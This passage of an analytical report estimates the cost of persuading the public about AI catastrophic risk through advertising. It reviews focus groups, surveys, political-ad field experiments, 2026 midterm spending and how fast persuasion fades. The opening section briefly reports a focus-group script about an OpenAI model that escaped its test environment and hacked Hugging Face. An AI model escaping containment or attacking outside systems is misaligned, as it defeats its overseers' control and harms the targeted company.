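Later focus groups suggest that the persuasiveness of messages about catastrophic risk depends on the evidence they present. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a script. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment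 and hacked the company Hugging Face. Both groups then found future dangers much more plausible. Many participants were horrified, and most of them hadn't heard of the incident before.

Engagious calls the persuasive effect sizable, but focus groups can't measure its size. The firm had no control group, and it also changed other parts of the script, including an open acknowledgment that the subject sounds like science fiction. The sessions give donors a message worth testing properly. Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign might not need to frighten people to win support for those policies.

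### Why before-and-after surveys give large numbers

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, began testing news articles and videos in December 2022. Its first study consisted of ten surveys, each of 50 Americans or Dutch people. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one item about AI risk, and made the list again. The Observatory counted someone as more aware if AI appeared only on the second list or had moved up. By this measure, awareness rose in an average of 40% of participants, with a range of 26 to 64% depending on the item. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

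In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Depending on the item, about 30 to 52% became more aware, and the average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

These numbers are far higher than any in the randomized experiments, partly because the Observatory counted people whose awareness rose without subtracting those who ranked AI lower than before. Under the same rule, 20% of people in AI Impacts' main poll would count as having moved, whereas the net figure is 5%.

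The missing control group makes this worse. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally mention AI when asked to name possible causes of extinction. They remember the video, and may also have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. A control group that watched a video about something else would show how many people change their lists without seeing the AI video.

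The small samples also limit comparisons between items. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better, citing an Economist video that raised awareness in 52% of viewers and two Fox News items that did so in about 30%. With 50 people per survey, each percentage has a margin of error of around 13 or 14 points. The items also differed in content as well as source.

Wilson's pilot study relied even more on self-reports. He had 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, each read one of four short texts, then asked how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Of the participants, 79% said their concern had increased, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

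The researcher asked nothing beforehand, so these answers are people's own accounts of how they changed. People are poor judges of this, and it is easy and polite to tell a researcher or a friend that his text made an impression. Someone who was already very worried could also report being "more concerned" without changing enough to count as persuaded. Taken at face value, 79% would mean that a campaign that reaches people for $0.20 each could persuade them for about $0.25 each, which is not credible.

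Wilson also cites a medium-sized statistical effect as confirmation that such texts work. That statistic (Cohen's f, 0.228 for concern) measures how much the four texts differed in their effects, and the differences were not statistically significant. It doesn't measure the effect of reading a text compared with reading nothing.

Self-selected audiences create a different problem. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, and Kestin then raised counterarguments and asked him questions. The event lasted about an hour.

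Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 whose answers changed, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%. This result is more believable than the Observatory's because it includes movement in both directions, but it took an hour of argument.

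These people started out much more worried than most. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. This self-selection can bias the result in either direction. People who come to such a talk may be unusually open to the argument, which would overstate its effect on the public, or they may already be convinced, which would understate it. Agreement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% before the talk to 96% after it, a net gain of two people.

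Of the 15 attendees who said they had heard only a little about the subject, the group closest to an ordinary advertising audience, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so people surprised by the talk might have concluded that they hadn't known much before. Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys, and those who lost interest were probably less likely to fill in the second one.

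Forced exposure affects the randomized experiments too. A control group does not fix this, because participants in the treatment group still read the messages far more attentively than the people an advertiser pays to reach.

### The trend that would have happened anyway

Outside events hardly affect the results when a survey asks the same questions twice within an hour. But a campaign lasts months, during which people hear about AI from many other sources.

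The Observatory has tracked how many Americans name AI, robots or computers when asked to list three possible causes of human extinction. Otto, who published the results, reports that the share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. He calls the method rough and puts little weight on the exact 24%, since some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. With 300 people in the survey, sampling error alone is about 5 points either way, but the rise is still too large to dismiss.

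AI was also gaining importance among Americans faster than any other issue, though it ranked only 30th of 40, according to Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026).

A campaign that surveyed the public before and after its advertisements would therefore see awareness go up even if nobody had watched them. To find its own contribution, it has to measure a comparison group at the same two times and subtract:

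> campaign effect = (change in the group that got the ads) − (change in the comparison group)

Suppose awareness rises from 15% to 25% in cities where the advertisements run, and from 15% to 24% in similar cities where they don't. The campaign added 1 percentage point. If it costs $0.20 to reach each person, the campaign costs $20 for each person it makes aware. An analyst who credited the campaign with all 10 points would report a cost of $2.

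Projecting an earlier trend forward is a poor substitute for a comparison group, because awareness doesn't rise at a steady rate. It rose by 3 points in the year to April 2024 and by 9 points between then and the latest survey. A dramatic incident during a campaign could double the trend. Subtracting the change in comparison cities can also remove part of the campaign's own effect, if people who saw the advertisements talk about them with friends in those cities. A national campaign has no unexposed cities, so its managers would have to withhold the advertisements from some people to create a comparison group.

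### A range for the immediate effect

The table ranks the studies by how well they isolate the effect of the message. It leaves out tests that only measured which messages people preferred.

| Study | Comparison | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Random assignment; control group read nothing | 10,800 | Belief that AI could cause catastrophe up 0.25 to 0.28 on a 1–5 scale |
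| Johanna | Random assignment to an article or a control group | 1,200 | "Extremely high" risk: 9% after the fearful article, 2% in the control group |
| AI Impacts | Before and after, with a placebo argument | About 570 | 20% up, 15% down in the main poll |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after, self-selected audience | 89 | Average estimate up 6 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory (April 2023) | Before and after, counting only increases | 350 | About 30 to 52% more aware |
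| Wilson | After only, people's own account of the change | 100 | 79% "more concerned" |

Among people who take in the message, a defensible range for the immediate rise in the share concerned about catastrophic risk is 1 to 9 percentage points. The upper end comes from Hoes and Gilardi's larger results, and the 7-point gain that Johanna found is below it. The lower end is 1 because Hoes and Gilardi's smallest effect works out at about 3 points, and more than half of that could be general unease about AI or a wish to give the expected answer.

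Gains in policy support are probably toward the lower end, at least for popular measures. In the AI Policy Institute's survey *The AI Safety Majority*, 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. That leaves 22% to persuade, so a 9-point gain would require persuading about two in five of them. A less popular measure, such as a ban on more powerful systems, leaves more people to persuade, but its opponents may also be harder to persuade.

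The effect per person reached by an advertisement is smaller still. If between a tenth and a half of the people an advertiser pays to reach take in the message, the range becomes 0.1 to 4.5 points. At $0.20 per person reached, that is about $4 to $200 per newly concerned person, before any of the effect fades. Experiments on political advertisements that ran normally, where people were free to ignore them, are the best available guide to which end is more realistic.

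## What field experiments on political advertising imply

In a field experiment on advertising, a campaign buys airtime or impressions for randomly chosen people or places and none for the others. Most people in the treatment group half-watch the ad or skip it, as they would any other. Researchers measure the outcome with an opinion poll that doesn't mention the ad or with official election results. This gives the effect per person the campaign paid to reach, which is the figure used in the cost formula, so an analyst doesn't have to guess how many people watched closely.

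According to Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of digital advertising on turnout*, field experiments also avoid most of the exaggeration in survey experiments, where participants pay unusual attention and answer right away. But the main field experiments are about candidates and elections, so a donor applying them to AI risk has to decide which kind of election the issue most resembles.

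### Television in Texas

In January 2006, Texas Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers randomize about $2 million of television and radio advertising. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes this as the first large experiment on paid political advertising. The researchers randomly chose when the ads would start in 18 of the state's 20 media markets, and how much television time each market would get in each of three weeks. The main ad showed landscapes and ordinary Texans while Perry talked about his pride in the state.

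Pollsters called a random sample of voters in each market every day and asked whom they preferred, without mentioning the ads. They called again five weeks later, just before the primary. In weeks when the television ads aired, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher on average, and the heaviest schedule raised it by about 6 points. The ads had almost no effect the following week (−0.17 points), and no effect remained by the primary. Radio ads had no statistically significant effect at any time.

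J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by a research center that specializes in randomized trials, includes a cost estimate. The heaviest schedule cost about $3 million a week, and a 5-point shift among 14 million voters is 700,000 people, so each persuaded person cost about $4.30. Reaching a voter cost about $0.21 a week, close to the $0.20 in the earlier invented campaign. But if the effect lasts only as long as the ads do, the $4.30 pays for one week of changed opinion. Keeping one person persuaded for a year would then cost about $220, assuming the ads keep working after months of exposure.

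The effect may not have disappeared completely. The 95% confidence interval around the later estimate runs from about −3 to +2.6 points, so more than half of the initial effect could have survived, in which case the cost per person still persuaded a week later would be about $8. An ad about pride in Texas also gives viewers little to remember, whereas one about AI risk could teach them something new.

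### Digital ads and election results

Online ads are easier to randomize over small areas, which lets researchers use actual vote counts instead of polls. Shortly before the 2018 midterm elections, a Democratic-leaning political action committee ran two gun control ads on Facebook and Instagram in randomly chosen ZIP codes in four Florida congressional districts. *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) compared voting in those ZIP codes with voting in the rest. The estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.7 to +1.6 points.

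The committee spent $60,000 and got about 1.13 million views of at least three seconds, or $53 per thousand views. About one in ten of those viewers watched to the end. If that is typical, the share of people who take in an online ad is near the bottom of the 10% to 50% range assumed earlier.

The Florida campaign was so cheap that even a small effect would have made it a bargain. If the ZIP codes with ads cast half a million votes, which is a rough guess, the committee spent $0.12 per voter. An effect of 1.6 points, which the experiment can't distinguish from zero, would then have meant about 8,000 extra votes at around $7 each.

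Coppock and colleagues combined their estimate with those from three earlier field experiments on digital ads, two American and one German. The earlier experiments had found effects of 1.6, 1.1 and 0.9 points, none statistically significant. The combined estimate is 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. At $0.20 per person reached, each additional vote would cost about $29.

### Whether a bigger dose would work

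Campaign professionals usually respond to such results by saying that the experiments test too little advertising. One pollster compared them to feeding one group a single potato chip and then checking whether their health had changed. USC Schaeffer Center's *The Price of Votes* makes the same argument, but its own evidence on a full-sized campaign isn't encouraging. In a panel that followed the same voters for 17 weeks of the 2016 presidential race, more than half hardly changed their views and very few switched sides. The panel had no control group, so it can't show whether the ads kept some people from switching.

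Aggarwal and colleagues answered the objection with an experiment on an entire advertising program. Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million over eight months of 2020 on digital ads against Donald Trump and in favor of Joe Biden. The experiment covered 2 million voters in five battleground states whom Acronym considered persuadable. Acronym withheld all its ads from a randomly chosen group and served the rest an average of 754 impressions each.

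The researchers measured whether people voted, not whom they voted for, so the experiment doesn't give a cost per persuaded person. Average turnout changed by −0.06 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.17. The program cost about $4.45 per voter, or $6 per thousand impressions. Even at the top of that interval, each additional person who voted would have cost about $2,600.

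The average may combine small effects in opposite directions. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among people who leaned toward Trump. The 0.7-point gap was statistically significant (p = 0.036), although the researchers added this comparison to their plan after seeing data on early voting. If Acronym had paid to reach only Biden leaners, each additional voter would have cost about $1,100. The ads may have changed what Trump leaners thought of him or only made them less enthusiastic, and turnout data can't distinguish between these explanations.

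These numbers are relevant to ControlAI's plan to show a tenth of Americans 30 impressions each, and to its hope that ads might keep working after hundreds of exposures. Acronym showed voters 25 times as many impressions, with little effect on turnout. The effect of one impression also can't be multiplied by the number of impressions. At the 0.05 points per impression that Chen and colleagues assume in their $100 estimate, 754 impressions would persuade 38% of the audience. But voters in battleground states were already seeing many messages about Trump and Biden, so the 754 impressions added little to what they knew. An unfamiliar message about AI might have a larger effect.

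Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 election. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, opinions of the candidates or turnout. Most presidential ads went to the candidates' own supporters, and fundraising ads were the most common kind, so many of the ads weren't meant to change anyone's mind.

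A Cato Institute research brief on this experiment estimates that digital advertising gained at most 30 net votes per $1,000, or at least $33 per vote. It compares this with 6 votes per $1,000 for television in earlier research, or $167 per vote. The comparison doesn't show that digital ads are cheaper, because the digital figure is a best case and the television figure is an ordinary estimate.

A separate estimate for television gives a similar cost. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) cites earlier research in which seeing 21 more Democratic than Republican ads raised the Democratic vote share by 0.3 points in presidential campaigns from 2004 to 2012. At $9 to $30 per thousand impressions, showing one person 21 ads costs $0.19 to $0.63, which works out to $63 to $210 per vote. Much of that gain came from changes in who voted, not from people changing sides.

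The same paper is about a field experiment on social media creators during the 2024 elections. The experiment's effects on attitudes were slightly larger than those in Broockman and Kalla's CNN experiment, whose participants watched for almost six hours a week for a month. If the same is true for videos about AI, that supports paying for videos people choose to watch, but a donor would still need to know what the creators cost per person.

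### Real ads in survey experiments

Researchers have also tested real campaign ads on survey participants. The effects measured in these experiments are larger than an ad would have in ordinary life, but they are precise enough to compare ads. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments on 49 ads during the 2016 presidential campaign, with 34,000 participants. According to a summary by the Climate Advocacy Lab, the ads slightly changed how much people liked the candidates but had no significant effect on whom they planned to vote for. The effect varied little with the ad's tone, sponsor or timing, or with the viewer's party.

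If people who had to watch the ads barely changed their votes, inattention can't be the only reason for the small effects in field experiments. Presidential candidates are an extreme case, though, because most voters have already heard a great deal about them by the time an ad appears.

In campaigns' own tests, ads had larger effects for less famous candidates. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed all 146 experiments that 51 mostly Democratic campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 participants. Because the archive was complete, campaigns couldn't report only their successes.

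The average ad changed vote choice by 0.8 percentage points in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 points in races for lower offices that year, and 2.3 points in races for lower offices in 2018. These are immediate effects on people who had agreed to watch, and the researchers expect much smaller ones in the field. If only a tenth of people take in an online ad, as the Florida figures suggest, the effects would shrink to between 0.08 and 0.23 points.

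Hewitt and colleagues also found that ads commonly did 50% better or worse than average. To check whether popular theories could predict which ads would do best, they compared positive with negative ads, ads with and without testimonials, and ads that tried to make viewers angry or enthusiastic. None of these features reliably predicted how well an ad did, and the ones that seemed to help in 2018 often didn't in 2020. The researchers' simulations suggest that a campaign should spend more than 10% of its media budget on testing ads.

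Replacing an average ad with one that is 50% more persuasive cuts the cost per persuaded person by a third. An expert's opinion about which AI message will work is a poor substitute for a randomized test, and the results of a test from 2025 may no longer apply after a year of news about AI.

### Elections without party labels

The most useful evidence on advertising about AI risk comes from comparing different types of election. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. The campaigns contacted voters by mail, by phone, at the door or through advertising.

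In the last two months before a general election, the average effect on vote choice was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, and could easily have been zero. On the most optimistic reading of the data, it was one voter in 175. The average effect was 3.23 points in ballot measures, where voters decide directly on a law or tax, and 4.51 points in primaries, where candidates of the same party compete.

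Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party cues, which are signals of which side a voter's party is on. A campaign can give people new information or make them think more about something they already know. In a general election, most voters can choose by party, and few facts about a candidate will outweigh that. By the last weeks, they have also heard most of what a campaign could tell them. A ballot measure on property taxes usually has no party label, and many voters have never thought about it.

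When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured the effect immediately, it averaged 2.13 points. In the few studies that measured again later, the effect had disappeared. So even in general elections, an early campaign can look successful if its effect isn't measured again.

Opponents' replies don't explain the missing effects. Most of the experiments randomized individuals, and a rival campaign couldn't have aimed its replies at the treatment group without knowing who was in it. If the party-cue explanation is right, a party label can prevent persuasion even when the other side spends nothing.

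The figures for primaries and ballot measures are less reliable than those for general elections. The average for primaries has a confidence interval from −1.4 to 10.4 points, and tiny studies with implausible effects, one of 42 points, raise the average. The two most precise primary studies found 0.4 points for automated calls and 1.4 for mail. For ballot measures, 12 of the 23 estimates come from a single study of mail, and their simple average is about 1.9 points.

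None of the primary or ballot measure experiments tested television or online advertising. Many tested conversations by phone or on the doorstep, which are much harder to ignore than a video. Kalla and Broockman also used the effect on just the people the campaign reached, where they could. A canvasser who finds only a quarter of voters at home has to knock on four doors to have one conversation, so the cost per persuaded voter is four times what the effect alone implies. The 1.9-point effect for mail is therefore a better starting point for an advertiser than the overall effect of 3.23 points.

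### Is AI risk like a ballot measure?

AI risk has some of the features that make voters persuadable on ballot measures. It is fairly new to most people, it involves policies instead of candidates, and neither party has a long record on it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In Engagious's 2026 focus groups, both conservatives and liberals found the danger more plausible after hearing about the attack on Hugging Face.

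Ballot measure experiments probably make issue advertising look better than it is, because they count votes at the moment when persuasion is most useful. A ballot measure campaign can time its ads so that people vote before they forget, but an opinion about AI has to last until a legislator reads a poll or a voter weighs the issue years later.

Many AI policies also start out far more popular than a typical ballot measure, which leaves fewer people to win over.

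The issue may also be acquiring party labels. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts two ads mentioning Big Tech by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for the industry. For the November 2026 midterms, it found messages about holding tech companies accountable in 136 races for Congress or governor, and Democratic campaigns used them more than four times as often as Republican campaigns did. By some estimates the ads cost $60 million.

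Voters may have begun to see a difference between the parties on AI. Earlier national polls found people unsure which party to trust, but in a newer poll of four competitive House districts, voters trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable by 7 to 10 points (Curi 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, Axios). The new poll came from a Democratic group that had some interest in the result, because it was about to spend $4 million on ads about AI in those districts.

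The AI industry has so far done little to make AI a partisan issue, although donors often worry that it will do so by running ads in response to theirs. The industry's main super PAC network (super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) has one arm for each party. So does its rival, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. The issue's association with a party comes mostly from Democratic candidates who attack tech companies, and many of these candidates want some of the same rules as the donors.

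Industry money made AI a more visible issue for voters, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). That may have helped donors who mainly want existing supporters of regulation to care more about it, but a fight between the parties makes it harder to win over Republicans who have never thought about AI.

### What the 2026 midterms can't tell

No randomized evaluation of the AI-themed ads from the midterms seems to have appeared. Few of the ads were about catastrophic risk. Tech Oversight searched for terms such as "data center," "big tech" and "kids online," and the most common theme was the cost of living or corruption. The group argues that this message works because campaigns test messages before paying to air them, and more than a hundred campaigns chose this one. That is some evidence, but the campaigns' tests are private and would have measured votes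 for a candidate, not worry about AI.

Election results are a poor substitute for an experiment. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, for The Next Web, that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats and that most of the Republicans they backed lost. They might also have lost without the money. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but people can oppose a data center because of their electricity bill without worrying about superintelligence.

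Such contests are weak evidence of whether advertising persuades voters, as the race with the most AI money shows. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and the industry's network spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, while Fortune (2026) gives $27 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom neither side had backed and who also campaigned on AI safety.

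Bores's loss is weak evidence that AI safety advertising failed to persuade voters, even though the advertising was expensive and persuasion should be easier in a primary. The winner agreed with Bores on AI safety, so the result can't show which side of the AI debate voters preferred. According to NBC News, one of the industry-backed ads attacked Bores because his former employer, the data company Palantir, worked for the immigration authorities. Voters learned nothing about AI from that ad.

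News coverage of the midterms also discusses ads made with AI tools, which are easy to confuse with ads about AI risk. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on ads made with these tools, and strategists thought they had swayed few voters, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Most of that money supported Republicans, and the ads attacked ordinary political opponents.

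A proper test would have cost little more. The group that spent $4 million in four House districts could have withheld ads from randomly chosen ZIP codes, as the committee in Florida did, and polled people in both sets of ZIP codes about AI policy.

### Dollars per person

The table converts the field results into costs per persuaded person. Where a study gives no usable cost, the table uses an assumed $0.20 per person reached, which buys about 22 impressions at $9 per thousand. "At least" means the cost is calculated from the most favorable effect the data allow.

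| Evidence | Cost per person reached | Effect (percentage points) | Cost per additional person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas television, while the ads aired (J-PAL) | $0.21 | 5 | $4 |
| Texas television, a week later (J-PAL) | $0.21 | −0.17 | At least $8 |
| Florida digital ads (Coppock and colleagues) | $0.12, assuming 500,000 voters | −0.04 | At least $7 |
| Four digital experiments combined (Coppock and colleagues) | $0.20, assumed | 0.7 | $29 |
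| Facebook and Instagram ads in 2020 (Cato Institute) | Not needed | Not needed | At least $33 |
| General elections, all methods (Kalla and Broockman) | $0.20, assumed | 0.13 | $154 |
| Ballot measures, mail only (Kalla and Broockman) | $0.20, assumed | 1.9 | $11 |
| 2020 digital program, turnout only (Aggarwal and colleagues) | $4.45 | −0.06 | At least $2,600 |

The $11 figure for ballot measures assumes that $0.20 of online advertising is as persuasive as campaign mail, which is the boldest assumption in the table. If the ads are half as persuasive, the cost doubles to about $21. The $4 figure for Texas is the only one based on a real advertising campaign at its real price with a clearly positive effect, but the change in opinion seems to have lasted about a week.

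For AI risk, a reasonable range for the effect per person reached is 0.1 to 2 percentage points, narrower than the 0.1 to 4.5 point range from the message experiments. At $0.20 per person reached, that means $10 to $200 per newly persuaded person, before any further fading of the effect. The general election result supports the bottom of the range, ballot measure mail supports the top, and the combined digital experiments fall in between. If AI becomes an ordinary party issue, the cost of the same advertising could rise from about $11 to about $154 per persuaded person.

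## How quickly changed opinions fade

The $10 to $200 range is the cost of persuading someone, but that person may not stay persuaded. In the Texas experiment, the effect of the governor's television ads had disappeared a week later. In other experiments, a third to a half of the effect remained after a month. Fading could double the cost of a lasting change of opinion or multiply it more than a hundredfold, depending on which of these experiments an AI risk campaign resembles.

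### How researchers measure decay

Researchers usually measure how quickly changed opinions fade by interviewing the participants in a randomized experiment again weeks later. The survival share is the later difference between the groups divided by the immediate difference.

The difference in opinion between people who saw a message and a control group can shrink because those who saw it return to their old opinion, or because the control group catches up. The control group could plausibly catch up on AI risk, since public awareness has been rising anyway. If a campaign convinces someone in January whom the news would have convinced in June, its effect on that person lasts five months, even if they keep the new opinion for good.

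Some participants don't come back for the second interview. If they are the ones who have lost interest and gone back to their old opinions, the effect looks more durable than it is. The problem is worse when dropout rates differ between groups, because the groups may then no longer be alike. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an experiment on correcting common misconceptions, 8% of the people assigned to read a textbook were missing after two months, compared with 11.2% of those who had discussed a misconception with a chatbot and 20% of those who had a neutral chat with one. Those who left had started out believing the misconceptions about as strongly as those who stayed. That is reassuring, but the lesson may still have affected them differently.

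Researchers can also measure fading without interviewing anyone twice. Pollsters question a fresh sample of voters every day, and researchers compare each person's answer with the ads that ran in their area that day, the day before, and so on. If last week's ads affect answers less than today's, the effect is fading. Nobody can drop out between interviews, but campaigns choose when to advertise, so researchers have to adjust for news and other campaigning that might coincide with the ads.

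### Television ads in real campaigns

*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to the 2000 presidential race, using about 12,000 telephone interviews and advertising records from the 75 largest media markets. Per viewing, ads that ran on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect as ads from the previous six weeks. The study found no effect among the 7% of people who said they never watched television news, which suggests that the measured effect came from the ads and not from other campaigning in the same places.

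The estimated half-life of the advertising's effect, the time it takes to shrink by half, was about four days. Some 5 to 10% of the effect remained after 42 days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was only one to two days, and there was no sign of an effect after about five. Few of those candidates advertised early, though, so a small lasting effect could have gone unnoticed. A check on the 2012 presidential race gave a half-life of about three days, with a lot of uncertainty.

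The four-day figure is also uncertain. When Hill and colleagues fitted different curves to the 2000 data, one gave a half-life of 2 days and another gave 11 days. The curves that fitted best fell steeply in the first few days and then flattened out.

They explain this shape by proposing that people form opinions in two ways. When asked which candidate they prefer, most people answer with whatever comes to mind, so an ad influences them only while they remember it. A few think about the ad as they watch, adjust their overall view, and keep the new view after forgetting the ad. The survey data can't show what anyone was thinking, but the explanation fits another result. Ads had a larger immediate effect in the 2006 races than in the presidential race, but it faded faster, so a large immediate effect doesn't mean the effect will last.

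Short-lived changes of opinion still matter if people act on them before they fade. In county election returns from 2000, ads from the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as ads from the previous six weeks. When Meg Whitman ran for governor of California in 2010, she outspent her opponent by $140 million to $25 million, mostly on summer advertising. She led until mid-September but lost the election. Hill and colleagues say that candidates in such races can win votes with advertising only temporarily.

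### Op-eds and chatbots

Effects have lasted longer when people spent several minutes on an argument. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read either nothing or one of five newspaper opinion pieces, which took two to four minutes to read and argued for libertarian positions such as a flat tax. About half of the initial effect remained after 10 days, with little further decline by day 30. 84% of participants answered the 10-day survey and 69% the 30-day survey, and dropping out seemed unrelated to what they had read. Some participants also did a distraction task at the 10-day survey, in case people were repeating answers they remembered.

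Two large studies from 2025 followed up with people who had talked to AI chatbots. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations averaged nine minutes. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect that OpenAI's GPT-4o had on people's opinions remained.

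In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Their main estimate is that 34% of the effect on candidate preference remained after more than a month. This fell to 25% when they assumed that the participants who missed the follow-up, about 16% of the total, had all gone back to their original opinion.

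Both figures come from measuring how much of each person's immediate change remained later. This is more precise than comparing the randomly assigned groups, but more open to bias, because people who change their minds easily may differ from people who don't. Comparing the groups gave a similar share, 26%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the change had faded completely.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest of these follow-ups. Chatbots moved opinions on British policy issues by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 1.9 points of that remained after a median of ten months. By then, the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders, who included champion debaters. But the humans had moved opinions by only about 5 to 8 points, so if the same share of their effect had lasted,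 roughly 1 point would remain, which is easy to miss. The result therefore doesn't show that human persuasion fades faster.

| Message | Opinion measured | Time since message | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television ads, 2000 (Hill and colleagues) | Presidential candidate | 4 days | About 50% |
| The same ads | Presidential candidate | 42 days | 5 to 10% |
| Television ads, 2006 (Hill and colleagues) | Candidates for lower offices | 5 days | About none |
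| Op-eds (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby) | Policy | 10 and 30 days | About 50% |
| Chatbot (Lin and colleagues) | Presidential candidate | Over a month | 25 to 34% |
| Chatbot (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | Policy | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Chatbot (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | Policy | 10 months | About 15% |

Most of these results are for shifts on an opinion scale, and the share of converts who stay persuaded may be lower than the share of the shift that lasts. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues with a video about college tuition, the gain in supporters faded faster than the effect on average opinion.

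### Whether information lasts longer

In the table, opinions about policies outlast preferences for candidates, but this may be partly because people received the messages differently. Voters saw the television ads for candidates in passing, among hundreds of others, while researchers paid participants to read an op-ed or talk to a chatbot about a policy. If the subject matters too, that would be good news for advertising about AI risk.

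The chatbot studies allow a fairer comparison between candidates and policies, because people gave both the same kind of attention. Opinion changes from conversations about candidates lasted almost as well as those from conversations about policies. This suggests that attention affects how long changes last more than whether the subject is a candidate, although the two studies also differed in country and method.

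New information may also help a changed opinion last. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby suggest that an op-ed works partly by bringing considerations to mind, which wears off within days, and partly by telling readers something they didn't know, which stays with them. That would explain why the effect hardly fell between day 10 and day 30. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded people most when they filled the conversation with checkable facts, but that result covers only the immediate effect, so it doesn't establish that facts make an opinion last.

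An ad about AI risk falls between these cases. It can tell viewers something new, but it lasts only 15 or 30 seconds, and many viewers pay little attention to it.

No known study has followed up with people who saw a message about AI risk. Kestin and Soares surveyed their Harvard audience just before and just after the talk. People who knew little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk by 12 percentage points on average, more than those who knew it better, but the survey doesn't show how long the change lasted. Follow-ups are also uncommon in related research. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of experiments on persuasion by AI, found that nearly all measured opinions only right after the message.

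A donor therefore has to use studies of other subjects to estimate how much of an ad's initial effect lasts. A reasonable range for the share left after one month is 5 to 50%, with the presidential ads near the bottom and the op-eds at the top. Counting only the effect that lasts a month multiplies the cost per persuaded person by 2 to 20. Ordinary ads probably belong in the lower half of the 5 to 50% range, because few viewers give them the attention that paid participants give an op-ed.

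### Two models of decay

To estimate the survival share on a date that nobody measured, an analyst has to assume a curve. The simplest is exponential decay, in which the effect halves again and again at equal intervals:

> survival share = 2^(−t/h)

If a message's effect has a half-life of 4 days, 30 days is 7.5 half-lives, and only about 0.55% of the effect is left (2^(−7.5) ≈ 0.0055). The cost per person still persuaded is then about 180 times the initial cost per person persuaded. If it initially costs $10 to persuade someone, it costs about $1,800 to have one person still persuaded on day 30.

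The alternative is that part of the effect fades and the rest is permanent:

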